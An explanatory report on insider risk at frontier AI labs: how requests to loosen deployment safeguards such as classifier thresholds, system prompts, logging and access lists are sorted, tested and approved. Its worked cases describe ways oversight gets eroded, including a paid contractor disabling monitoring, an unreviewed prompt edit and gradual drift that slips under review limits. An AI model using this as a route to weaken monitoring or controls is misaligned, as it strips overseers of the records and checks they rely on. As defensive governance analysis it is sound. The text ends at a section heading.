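# Insider threats to frontier AI labs: how staff requests to loosen deployment rules are reviewed, and why they are hard to police

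## What deployment rules are and who inside a lab can ask to loosen them

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, still control a model after training it. They decide which requests it should refuse, who may use it and how heavily, and which conversations to record. A deployment rule is any setting or policy that determines what a model may do once it is in use, for whom, or under what monitoring. Safeguards are the measures that enforce these rules, such as filters, logs and access limits.

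Staff have to change these rules, because a rule written before release will turn out too strict in some places and too lax in others. A loosening request is a request from inside the company to weaken a rule, remove it or add an exception. Most such requests are probably reasonable, but they are an awkward security problem because the person asking already has an account and the trust of colleagues, and the company itself carries out the change.

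### The layers that hold the rules

The deepest layer is the model's training. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe how developers usually shape a model's responses during training, partly by using human feedback on its answers, and then add guardrails to catch responses that could cause significant harm. To loosen a rule here, a team has to train and release a new version. That is slow, many people see it happen, and the change reaches everyone who uses the new version. The extreme case is the helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, which labs use for research and testing.

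The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it, is much easier to change because it is ordinary text. An engineer with the right permission can edit a sentence in minutes, and the new wording applies to every conversation that loads it, with no retraining. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts prompts as part of an AI system, alongside the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model), because prompts strongly influence what the system can do. On that view, editing the prompt changes the product. In 2025, for example, unreviewed edits to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok altered its answers.

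Classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block forbidden ones. A classifier typically produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it blocks. Staff can loosen the filtering by raising the threshold, dropping a category, or exempting one customer's account. These changes don't alter the main model. Users only see that a previously blocked question now gets an answer.

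Usage limits cap how many requests an account can send or how long an automated task can run. Changing a limit often affects a single account, and it alters how much one person can use the model but not what the model will answer.

Monitoring covers the logs, the automatic alerts and the people who read them. If someone switches off logging for a group of accounts, users don't notice. An investigator discovers the gap when looking for a record that was never kept.

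Finally, access lists determine who can use which version of a model. They matter as much inside the company as outside it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors hold each level of access, from querying the model to handling its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. Someone added to such a list has the new access as soon as they log in.

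Because the layers overlap, loosening one can look harmless. The team that runs the classifier can loosen it on the assumption that the model's training will still produce a refusal, while the training team relaxes a refusal on the assumption that the classifier will catch the worst cases. Each team's reasoning holds only if the other leaves its layer unchanged. In their advice on reporting, Delaney and colleagues do not think that an updated system prompt should by itself require a new risk report for a model the lab has already assessed, but they warn that small changes can add up to a system notably riskier than the one assessed. Excluding prompt updates is sensible for reports to a regulator, but it would be a poor rule for internal review because a single sentence in a prompt can reach so many people.

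The switches that turn filters off are also legitimate. The security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a provision that lets privileged administrators enable and disable policy filters under conditions the organisation defines. The provision covers filters on data moving between computer systems, not AI classifiers, but the same principle applies to an AI lab, which needs someone who can turn a filter off and written conditions for when they may do so.

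### Insider risk includes harm without malice

NPSA, the British government's technical authority for personnel security, defines an insider as anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It defines insider risk as the likelihood and impact of harm from that person's "action or inaction". Until May 2023, its definition covered only people who exploited legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intended to, which was closer to the everyday idea of an insider threat as a spy or a thief. NPSA explained that its research pointed to harm from unintentional as well as deliberate activity. It also cited a literature review, which found that most definitions of "insider" are based on access and don't mention malice.

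The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes the same position. Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines the threat as the possibility that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. CISA's examples of insiders include contractors, vendors and the people who develop an organisation's products, so the term covers much of an AI lab's staff. The agency divides unintentional threats into accidents and negligence, and says negligent insiders generally know the policy and choose to ignore it. CISA revised its longer guide on the subject on September 9, 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the guide covers malicious, negligent and unintentional acts. The guide's new material on AI is of limited help to a lab because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers the use of AI to manipulate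 or deceive but does not assess AI's role in insider incidents more broadly.

Two other points from this literature apply closely to requests to loosen deployment rules. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) gathers the official American definitions and concludes that an act can count as an insider threat even if the insider believes it is righteous or harmless. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security community, uses the term unintentional insider for someone who, without malicious intent, "substantially increases the probability of future serious harm", so the term can apply before any harm has occurred.

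Some writers define "insider" more narrowly. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and Delaney and colleagues write mostly about rogue employees. A narrow definition suits a team that vets staff or investigates crimes, but it doesn't suit reviews of changes to deployment rules because it leaves out the honest employee with a bad idea. The better definition for these reviews is a person with authorised access, whether employee, executive or contractor, who can cause harm with it, intentionally or not.

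The official definitions from CISA, NPSA and INSA all describe harm to the organisation, its information or its people. This leaves a gap, because when a lab loosens a safeguard, the person hurt may well be a stranger, and the company may lose nothing for a long time.

### Who asks, and for what

Imagine that five requests reach the same reviewer in one week.

Hospital toxicologists tell a support engineer that a classifier keeps blocking their questions about poisons. She asks to raise the blocking threshold for that topic. She means well and is right about the toxicologists, but the change as written would also apply to every other user.

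A researcher wants access to a helpful-only model, though none of his projects need it. He is curious how the model answers without refusals. He would probably try it for an afternoon and then forget about it, leaving one more account with access that someone could steal or misuse.

An account manager has a large customer ready to sign on Friday. The customer wants a higher usage limit and wants the lab to stop logging its prompts. It may have a legitimate privacy reason for the second request, but the account manager's bonus depends on the deal, so he is badly placed to judge whether that reason is good enough.

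A chief executive might watch the model decline a political question during a demonstration and tell an engineer to delete the line that caused the refusal from the system prompt that evening. The line may be silly, but everyone who would normally check the edit works for the chief executive. Martin and Mercer list authority over others among the things that make insiders well placed to do harm.

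A contractor asks to exempt some test accounts from monitoring for two weeks, saying that logging slows his performance tests. An outside group is paying him to ask. CISA calls this a collusive threat, in which an insider works with someone outside to compromise the organisation.

The reviewer cannot see the payment behind the contractor's request, which on paper looks as ordinary as the support engineer's and asks for much less than the chief executive's. A process that judges requests by the requester's character will therefore fail when character matters most. It is safer to ask what the change would permit if the requester were honest but mistaken, and then what it would permit if the stated reason were false.

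Background checks are of limited help because most known insiders became harmful after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer. They also observe that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Asking to loosen a deployment rule is a way to do that through official channels. Martin and Mercer concede that the evidence for many established personnel security practices is limited. The AI companies do not claim to have solved the problem either. Delaney and colleagues cite a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said its security standard at the time could not defend against sophisticated insiders.

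Motive still matters after the fact because it affects the remedy. The overview *Malicious Insider Threats* recommends better training or procedures against honest mistakes, and stronger engagement with workers against negligence, but neither would have stopped the contractor. Suspicion can also do harm. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) describes the goodwill of insiders as essential both to keeping intentional risk low and to the organisation's success. If the support engineer feels treated as a suspect, she may keep the next problem to herself or fix it without asking.

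### How this differs from stealing a model

Theft of model weights is the most clearly defined insider crime. Someone makes an unauthorised copy. Delaney and colleagues explain that the developer then loses control of the model, because whoever holds the copy can train away its safety measures and run it without the developer's safeguards. Since the thief never has permission to copy the weights, a company can look for the copying itself, using tools that detect or block large data transfers.

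Someone who asks to loosen a deployment rule has legitimate access to the ticketing system and perhaps to the setting itself, and their reason may be good. If the reviewers agree, the change goes out through the same channel as every other change that day. Tools that detect unauthorised activity won't flag it, because the company authorised it.

Delaney and colleagues analyse insider threats in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Someone asking to loosen a deployment rule needs hardly any means, since the company's own engineers may do the technical work, and there may be no motive to detect. That seems to leave the company with control over little except opportunity, which in practice means the process the request goes through.

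The delay between a change and its effects makes this harder still. Suppose the support engineer's threshold goes up in March, and in September a stranger asks the model something the classifier would have blocked in February and uses the answer. By then the engineer may have moved to another team, and no one will connect the two events unless somebody recorded the change and the reason for it.

A loosened rule is easier to reverse than a theft, because the company still controls the model and can quickly restore the old setting if it knows what that was. It cannot take back the answers the model gave in the meantime. Loosening a rule can also enable a theft, since a wider access list may be the first thing a thief needs.

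### Three controls and the order of the work

Security practice has three long-standing controls for situations in which a trusted person could do damage, and NIST sets out all of them.

*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access the job needs. The account manager in the example should not be able to change a customer's logging himself, so that he has to ask. In a sense, this control is why loosening requests exist, since staff who could edit every setting would not need to file them.

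*Two-person approval* means that a second authorised person must approve a change before it can be made. NIST calls this dual authorization and describes it as a way to reduce insider risk. It advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people do not collude, and to weigh the danger of delay when safety requires an immediate response. When a request is well-meaning, the second person helps mainly by knowing something the first does not, since two people with the same mistaken belief will both approve the change.

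*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that the person who wants a change does not also approve or check it. Two-person approval does not guarantee this. If the chief executive's engineer gets a signature from a teammate who has the same boss and the same deadline that evening, the edit has two approvals but no independent review. NIST also requires that the staff who administer access not administer the audit function, because otherwise they could alter the evidence of what they did.

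A lab applies these controls in six steps. The order matters because each step depends on a written result from the one before it.

1. **Sort.** Someone establishes whether the change loosens a rule, which layer it touches and how much harm it could do.
2. **Review.** People who understand the risk examine the request and test the reason that the requester gives.
3. **Decide.** A named person with the authority to do so approves the request, refuses it or sends it back, and records why.
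4. **Limit.** The approval covers particular accounts, uses and dates. The toxicologists might get their exemption while the threshold for everyone else stays where it is.
5. **Monitor.** While the change is live, staff watch for the misuse that the reviewers had in mind.
6. **Audit.** Someone outside the team compares what changed with what the reviewers approved, using the audit log, a protected record of who changed or accessed what, when, and with whose approval.

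## Deciding which changes need review

Sorting is the first of the six steps. A lab can only sort changes to settings it knows about, so it needs an inventory of safety-relevant settings. A setting is safety-relevant if changing it could let a model do more harm, give more people access to a harmful capability, or stop the company from noticing either.

### Building the inventory

A lab will find more of its safety settings by following a single conversation through the product than by asking each team for a list, which will cover the obvious ones. This means writing down every setting that could have changed the outcome, from the user's login to the stored record. The results will include the system prompt and the classifier thresholds, along with settings that engineers tend to treat as matters of speed or cost, such as whether a message goes through unchecked when the classifier is slow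 to respond, or how long the logs are kept. The lab then has to repeat the exercise for its internal tools and for customers who connect their own software, because these may run with different settings. It can check the finished list against the change history by looking for past changes that altered what the model refused but involved settings not on the list.

An entry for the classifier that blocked the hospital toxicologists might look like this, with invented figures:

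- Setting: blocking threshold of the dangerous chemistry classifier
- Rule it enforces: no help with poisoning people or making chemical weapons
- Approved value: the threshold that reviewers accepted at the last full review, with the date
- Reach: all users, 10 million conversations a day
- Measured effect: catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest
- Documents that rely on it: the safety report for the current model
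- People who can change it: four engineers on the filtering team
- Owner: one named member of the safeguards team, with a deputy
- Way back: restore the previous value, which takes ten minutes

A rule's owner is responsible for what it permits, which is a different job from keeping the software running. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to the documents that frontier developers publish. They found that the documents describe controls such as access restrictions and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), but not who writes the policies that these controls enforce. The companies may well have policy owners internally. Without them, each control can work perfectly while the policy it enforces gets steadily weaker. The owner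 also shouldn't be someone, such as the account manager, whose targets become easier to meet when the rule is loosened.

An inventory goes out of date quickly if engineers can change settings by hand in an administrator's console. In plans from October 2024 that remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed that engineers define all new production infrastructure in code and that the security team review changes to it. The same approach suits deployment rules, because when a threshold is a line in a file, every edit leaves a record of the old and new values, and software can alert the owner.

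### Sorting by direction, severity, reach and reversibility

A change loosens a rule if anything the old setting blocked, limited or recorded would get past the new one. Many changes loosen a rule in some ways and tighten it in others. A new classifier might catch more fraud but fewer cases of dangerous chemistry, and the team proposing it will naturally describe it as an improvement. The safe convention is to treat a mixed change as a loosening.

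Tightening should be fast, because someone who spots an attack can't wait for a committee. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that the published frameworks name someone with authority to expand a deployment but no one with authority to contract it, so a lab should write down who may tighten each setting. Tightening has drawbacks too, as the toxicologists found, so the owner should check each change the next working day. Restoring the approved value afterwards needs only the owner's agreement, since reviewers have already accepted it, but any looser value needs a new request.

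Severity means the worst harm the rule exists to prevent, even if that harm is unlikely. Published definitions set the threshold very high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the gravest risks, reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A lab that reviewed only changes that could cause harm on that scale would miss a change that helped stalkers find their victims, so it needs its own scale for everyday settings, with a much lower starting point.

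Reach is the number of users affected. Reversibility depends on how quickly an engineer can restore the old value and on whether the effects of the change can be undone. Publishing a model's weights is permanent. If the company stops logging some accounts for two weeks, it can switch logging back on, but it can't recover the logs for those two weeks.

It is tempting to score these factors and average them. That would be a mistake, because a tiny reach would then cancel out a catastrophic severity, and a request for one person to use an unrestricted model would look minor. The most worrying factor should set the level. One workable scheme has four levels:

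| Level | Which changes | Examples | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Record | Tightening, and edits that tests show have no effect on behaviour | Blocking a newly discovered type of scam; fixing a spelling mistake in the system prompt | The owner logs the change and checks it the next working day |
| 1: Owner approval | Loosening with minor possible harm, few accounts and an easy way back | Raising one established customer's usage limit by a fifth | The owner and a second authorised person approve it |
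| 2: Safety review | Loosening that could cause serious harm, reaches most users or leaves a permanent gap in the records | Exempting hospital accounts from the chemistry filter; deleting a line from the main system prompt; switching off logs for test accounts | Reviewers outside the requesting team examine it before it goes live |
| 3: Full reassessment | Loosening that could contribute to mass casualties, that no one can undo or that contradicts a safety report | Raising the chemistry threshold for everyone; publishing the weights | The lab reassesses the safeguards as a whole before anyone decides |

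The five requests from the previous section fall at different levels. The support engineer's request is at level 3 as written because it raises the threshold for everyone. It drops to level 2 if she narrows it to hospital accounts, which gives her a good reason to do so. The account manager's ticket contains a usage limit at level 1 and a logging change at level 2, and the owners should split it so that the logging change doesn't pass along with the easier request. The chief executive's edit is at level 2 because it reaches every conversation, whoever asks for it. The contractor's request is also at level 2, though it looked like the smallest of the five, because it would leave a gap in the records. The researcher's request is at level 2 because of the harm a helpful-only model could do, and it rises to level 3 if the model could give real help with weapons.

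The requester can propose a level of review, but the owner should set it based on the actual edit rather than the ticket's description, because people who want something approved tend to describe it as small. When the owner is unsure, the change goes up a level. But if a lab sends every change to full reassessment, its staff will learn to avoid asking.

### What the published triggers cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to a rule for changes after release. It applies to new models and to any "significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model that means earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releasing the weights and adding significant new features. In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal OpenAI committee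 that reviews safeguards, decides whether the framework covers a model. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final deployment decision.

OpenAI's examples are all large changes. Whether the trigger would cover a change to a classifier depends on how precise the earlier report was. OpenAI says it identifies a measure of effectiveness and a required threshold for each safeguard. Suppose a report says that a classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and must never fall below 93%. A change that lowers detection to 90% plainly makes that report out of date. If the report says only that classifiers block dangerous requests, that statement is still true at 90%, and arguably at 60%.

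Two other provisions of the framework could apply. OpenAI says it will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but that evidence would normally come after the change. An appendix on security calls for a formal process to authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure, with approval by several people for critical infrastructure. Read broadly, that covers every setting in the inventory, but it is listed among the security controls and doesn't mention system prompts or classifier thresholds, so a product team could reasonably think it was meant for servers.

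Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will update its model report for a model subject to the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. They do not include a weakened safeguard, although the general wording would cover a serious enough case. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A lab that loosened several filters but did not change the model could therefore pass the six-month check without a new report, unless someone had already argued that the changes were material.

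The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. New guidelines followed in September, but according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to public release. That rule does not specify what happens when someone changes a safeguard on a model that is already public.

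Anthropic addresses weakened safeguards more directly. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months describing its protections. It commits to either keeping to that description or tracking and reporting "noteworthy" changes, including temporary ones. These disclosures generally appear in a later risk report, so they can come months after the change. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes, as opposed to temporary ones, do not significantly increase risk. That provision would not cover a three-week exemption, even though someone could easily misuse it in that time. The policy calls for extra analysis between reports when models are more capable or riskier, but not when protections are weaker.

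Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, provides for a risk assessment when a new frontier model first goes to outside users, and again when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that version 3.0 also extended safety case reviews, which examine the argument that a model's risks are acceptably low, to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels. When introducing the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would keep reviewing its safeguards after deployment, which could in principle catch a loosened filter. The company published version 3.1 in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called its new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement.

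The companies' review triggers use the words "significant", "material", "noteworthy" and "meaningful", but none gives a number for how large a change to a safeguard must be to qualify. A public policy can't reasonably be expected to list every threshold. But someone inside the company has to turn those words into limits for each setting, because otherwise the person who wants the change will decide whether it is significant.

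General security standards leave the organisation to decide which changes need review. NIST's control on configuration changes, CM-3, is one example. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a copy of the control, an organisation must first determine and document which types of change it will control. It then reviews proposed changes of those types with security and privacy in mind, records its decisions and keeps the records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* includes NIST's explanation that the control extends to configuration settings and to unscheduled or unauthorised changes. Thresholds and prompts easily count as configuration settings, but CM-3 requires a lab to review changes to them only if the lab includes them among the types of change it controls.

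A companion control, *CM-4 Impact Analyses*, requires the organisation to analyse a change for its potential security and privacy impacts before making it, using people with the skills to do so. Open Security Architecture, drawing on NIST's discussion, adds that the analysis covers how a change might affect existing controls and whether the organisation needs additional ones. For a classifier, this means measuring detection under a new threshold before it goes live. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal systems, according to the US Department of Education's configuration standards (2025). OpenAI says its security practices align with it, which is a voluntary choice. Because the controls address security and privacy, a lab that followed both exactly would still have to define harm to strangers as an impact to look for.

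### Why the benefit shows up before the cost

Suppose users have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 10 of them are seriously harmful. The classifier in the inventory catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. The product team proposes raising the threshold, which would cut wrongful blocks to 0.2% but lower detection to 90%.

| Average per day | Before | After |
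|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations wrongly blocked | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 9.5 | 9 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 0.5 | 1 |

The benefit is large and visible within hours. The system counts every block, so the total on the team's dashboard drops by more than half on the first day. Complaints fall, and the toxicologists write to say thank you. Over a year, the filter blocks about 11 million fewer harmless conversations.

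After the change, the classifier misses one more conversation every two days, or about 183 more a year. Nobody sees these conversations, because the classifier didn't flag them. The company can see catches, which fall from 9.5 to 9 a day on average. But the daily number of catches would vary by about three in either direction by chance, so a drop of half a catch would take months to stand out, even if the number of people trying to misuse the model stayed constant. Reading conversations at random hardly helps, because a team that read 10,000 a day would find a missed one about once every 2,000 days before the change and once every 1,000 days after it.

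The change would even improve the classifier's precision, a common measure of quality, from about one harmful conversation in every 5,300 blocked to about one in 2,200. Someone who looked only at precision would conclude that the change had made the classifier better.

The lab can fix this by measuring in advance how many more harmful conversations the classifier would miss at the new threshold. It keeps a set of, say, 1,000 known harmful conversations and runs the classifier on them at both thresholds. Misses would rise from about 50 to about 100, which is far too big a difference to be chance, and the test could take an afternoon. The test isn't perfect, because the set contains only the kinds of misuse the lab already knows about, and people who mean harm will change their wording. But it does let the request form show the added misses next to the benefit. The form should give the number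 of misses as well as the detection rate, since "detection falls by five points" and "misses double" describe the same change but sound very different.

The lab may still be right to approve the change, which spares 60,000 harmless conversations for each extra harmful one it lets through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the harmful conversation contains. Most people would accept it for a classifier that deals with crude insults, but this one deals with chemical weapons, so the change belongs at level 3. The reviewers should ask whether an exemption for hospitals would provide most of the benefit with much less risk.

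### How small changes add up

The product team could reach the same threshold without a full review. Suppose the lab requires one only when a change lowers detection by more than two percentage points. Over a year, the team makes five changes, each of which lowers detection by one point and has a sensible reason. Each change adds only one missed conversation every ten days, but by the end of the year detection has fallen to 90% and misses have doubled, just as with the single large change. This could happen without anyone planning it, since five different engineers could each have made one change without knowing about the others.

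The problem is worse when more than one layer is loosened, because the effects multiply. Suppose that a second check, which reads conversations after they end, misses one in five of the harmful ones that get past the classifier, and that together the two layers miss 0.1 a day. If the owner of each layer accepts a change that doubles that layer's misses, the total rises fourfold, to 0.4 a day. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. If they tend to miss the same conversations, the second check was already giving less protection than its owner thought.

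Carlucci and colleagues call a similar process correlated control drift. In their model of a lab that uses an AI coding agent internally, staff accumulate permission exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the volume of work grows and the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment is rational, but they all loosen control because they respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and fatigue with false alarms. Code review doesn't catch the drift because reviewers judge one change at a time. The researchers based the model on public documents and did not observe drift inside a company, so the model shows how drift could happen but not how common it is.

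The remedy is to measure every change against the values that reviewers accepted at the last full review, not the most recent setting. In the example, this baseline is 95%. The first two changes bring detection to 93%, which is within the two-point limit. The third would bring it to 92%, three points below the baseline, so it goes to full review even though it lowers detection by only one point. The engineer who proposes it may find this unfair, because she is asking for no more than each of her colleagues did.

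The baseline only works if the people it constrains can't move it. A full review can set a new baseline, but neither the owner of a setting nor the team that wants the change can do so alone. The lab should also keep the original test conversations unchanged so that results stay comparable over time, and put newly discovered kinds of misuse in a separate set. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exemptions, which don't show up in an average detection rate.

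Anthropic has published one such baseline. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, the first version of its filters. A fixed minimum is much harder to weaken gradually than a promise to avoid significant changes. But if the current filters are much better than the first ones, the company could give up most of that improvement and still meet the minimum. The policy also promises equally or more robust measures over time, which suggests that Anthropic does not intend to do this, but it doesn't say how to measure robustness.

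A baseline can also become outdated when nobody has changed a setting. If the number of conversations doubles and the share of harmful ones stays the same, monitoring that still catches 95% of them will miss twice as many. A new model can make each miss more dangerous because it gives better answers, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that monitoring tuned to the old model may not suit the new one. The lab should therefore repeat the measurements whenever it replaces the model, and treat a worse result like a request to loosen the rules.

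## Reviewing a request and checking it twice

The support engineer has narrowed her request from loosening the dangerous chemistry classifier for everyone to raising its blocking threshold for twelve hospitals whose toxicologists can't get answers about poisons. That makes it a level 2 change, so people outside her team have to examine it before it goes live. The figures in her case are illustrative.

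### Writing the request down

A usable request includes the exact edit, with the old value, the new value and the list of accounts. It also includes evidence of the problem that a stranger could inspect, what else the requester tried, and the worst misuse she can think of. A ticket that reads "hospitals blocked, please raise threshold" gives a reviewer nothing to check. With the hospitals' agreement, the engineer attaches 200 of their questions that the classifier blocked over the past month. Almost all are about patients who have already swallowed something.

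Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, when the company accepts a model's most serious risks, it documents a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Such conditions would be useful on the request form too. The engineer could write that her exemption is reasonable as long as only clinical staff can log in to these accounts and somebody reads the conversations that later checks flag. If a hospital then gives its students a shared login, anyone who reads the ticket can see that the justification no longer holds, even if the engineer has left the company.

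A page is enough for a level 2 request, but a level 3 request needs something closer to a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI wrote those guidelines for training runs and treats full safety cases as an aspiration, but the format would suit a proposal to raise the chemistry threshold for everyone.

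### Measuring the change before anyone approves it

Someone other than the engineer who made the request should do the impact analysis, or at least choose the tests, because she will naturally pick tests that address the questions she wants answered.

The analyst starts with the other safeguards and finds that hospital accounts have an unusual privacy setting, under which the lab deletes their logs after seven days. The team that reads flagged conversations once a month would find most of them gone. This hardly mattered while the classifier blocked most of the dangerous questions, but if the exemption goes ahead, someone will have to read the flagged conversations every week.

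The analyst then tests the changed system on a copy of the product with the live model and system prompt, since a classifier that works well alone may work differently alongside them. He runs the 200 blocked questions through it, then the lab's 1,000 known harmful conversations. He also tests a narrower change that a colleague suggested, which keeps the threshold the same but lets these accounts ask about diagnosing and treating poisoning.

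| Test result | Current setting | Requested threshold | Treatment questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital questions answered, of 200 | 0 | 184 | 170 |
| Harmful conversations missed, of 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 60 |

The requested threshold would allow 14 more hospital questions than the narrower change, but the classifier would miss 140 more harmful conversations. Those misses could happen only on the twelve hospitals' accounts, so the main worry is a stolen hospital password. About one harmful attempt in five would get past the classifier with the requested threshold, compared with about one in seventeen with the narrower change. The reviewers can read the ten test conversations that the classifier would newly miss under the narrower change.

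The analyst runs two more tests, which take only minutes. He sends a harmful question from an ordinary account to confirm that the exemption hasn't spread beyond the hospitals. Then he restores the old setting to confirm that the change can be reversed.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that include testing updated classifiers before deployment. A lab with a rule like that should make clear that it also covers new thresholds and exemptions, because an engineer who changes only a threshold could honestly believe that she hasn't updated the classifier.

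### What the reviewer asks

The request now goes to a chemist on the safeguards team, who doesn't report to the support manager and gains nothing if the hospitals are happy. She needs answers to six questions:

1. What exactly will change, and does the edit match the description?
2. Has anyone shown that the problem exists?
3. What could someone do with this change if the stated reason were false?
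4. Which other safeguards does the change rely on, and have their owners agreed?
5. Would something smaller solve most of the problem?
6. How would the lab find out that the change had gone wrong, and who would reverse it?

The third question covers the possibility that the engineer is untrustworthy without accusing her of anything, so the list doesn't include a direct question about her trustworthiness. The reviewer can put the third question to an executive in the same words.

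The chemist should refuse a request if the problem does not exist, or if the possible harm is serious and the lab cannot measure the change's effect or watch for misuse. She should approve it as written if the tests show a real benefit, the added risk is acceptable for that kind of harm, and no smaller change would do. She should approve a narrower version if it keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the risk. That decision is easy here because the table shows that the treatment exemption delivers 170 of the 184 answers and adds 10 misses instead of 150.

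The decision would be harder if the analyst had been too busy to run the harmful conversations. The chemist might not be able to explain why the new threshold was dangerous, and the engineer might take that as a reason to go ahead. But the engineer should have to show that the threshold is safe, because the request would remove a protection the lab has already judged necessary. The chemist should send the request back and say which test she needs. If she approved it on a promise to test later, the lab would have no evidence during the riskiest period.

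A reviewer who refuses a request should explain why and say what would change their mind. They should also answer quickly, because the toxicologists have patients and the engineer will eventually look for a way around a process that takes three weeks. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should pass to a deputy and never be approved by default.

### Enforcing the second approval with software

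The chemist's approval is the first of two. The classifier's owner gives the second and makes the final decision.

In a company where review is customary but not enforced, the engineer might post a link in a chat channel, wait for two thumbs-up and make the edit herself. Nothing would stop her from editing first and asking afterwards, or from making a slightly different edit from the one her colleagues saw. A compulsory check is meant to prevent unreviewed changes like the one made to Grok's system prompt in 2025.

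To make the check compulsory, the lab keeps the setting in a file that nobody can edit directly. The engineer submits a proposed edit, and the software applies it only if all of these conditions hold:

- Two different people have approved it, and neither is the requester.
- Both are on the list of approvers for this setting.
- Both have confirmed their identity with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough.
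- Both approved this exact version. If anyone alters the edit afterwards, the approvals lapse.
- The request includes the test results.

The list of approvers and the software that enforces the check need protection too. Someone who could add a friend to the list, or switch off the check, could then loosen any setting. Changes to either should also need two approvals, even when an administrator makes them.

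NIST warns that dual authorization, its version of this control, can cause delays in emergencies. But few emergencies call for a looser setting. If a faulty classifier starts blocking everyone, the owner can restore the last approved version without a second approval.

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. The second person therefore approves one period of access for a stated reason, rather than vouching for a colleague indefinitely. Anthropic says the system also makes it less likely that a single compromised account will expose the weights.

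The two-party system protects against insiders less than it first appears to. The security standard that Anthropic was implementing covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. It defines the sophisticated group by access rather than skill, and the group includes anyone who can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Almost by definition, then, the standard does not cover the people who use the two-party system. The system still makes theft harder for them, because they need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

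Anthropic handles changes to code separately. For repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, it requires additional reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures on every edit, and designated teams to own the critical parts. It also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. These measures would protect a classifier threshold stored in one of those repositories, but it is unclear from Anthropic's description whether thresholds are stored there. In its shorter announcement of the safeguards, Anthropic likewise presented two-party authorisation as a control on access to weights.

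OpenAI's disclosures have a similar gap. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists multi-party approval, encryption and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased model weights. In November 2026, OpenAI described a staged approach to deployment. The company contains models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against large-scale misuse when they reach the public. The toxicologists' exemption wouldn't trigger the safety review between stages because the model is already public. The approval rule for critical infrastructure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not cover the exemption either.

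Labs have good reason to apply two-person control to weights first. Few people need access to them and a theft can't be undone, whereas staff adjust prompts and thresholds all the time. Both companies may also require two approvals for safety-relevant settings without having said so publicly. Outside evaluators should ask about those settings specifically, because a lab can truthfully say it has two-person control of weights without having it for settings.

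### Releasing it to one hospital first

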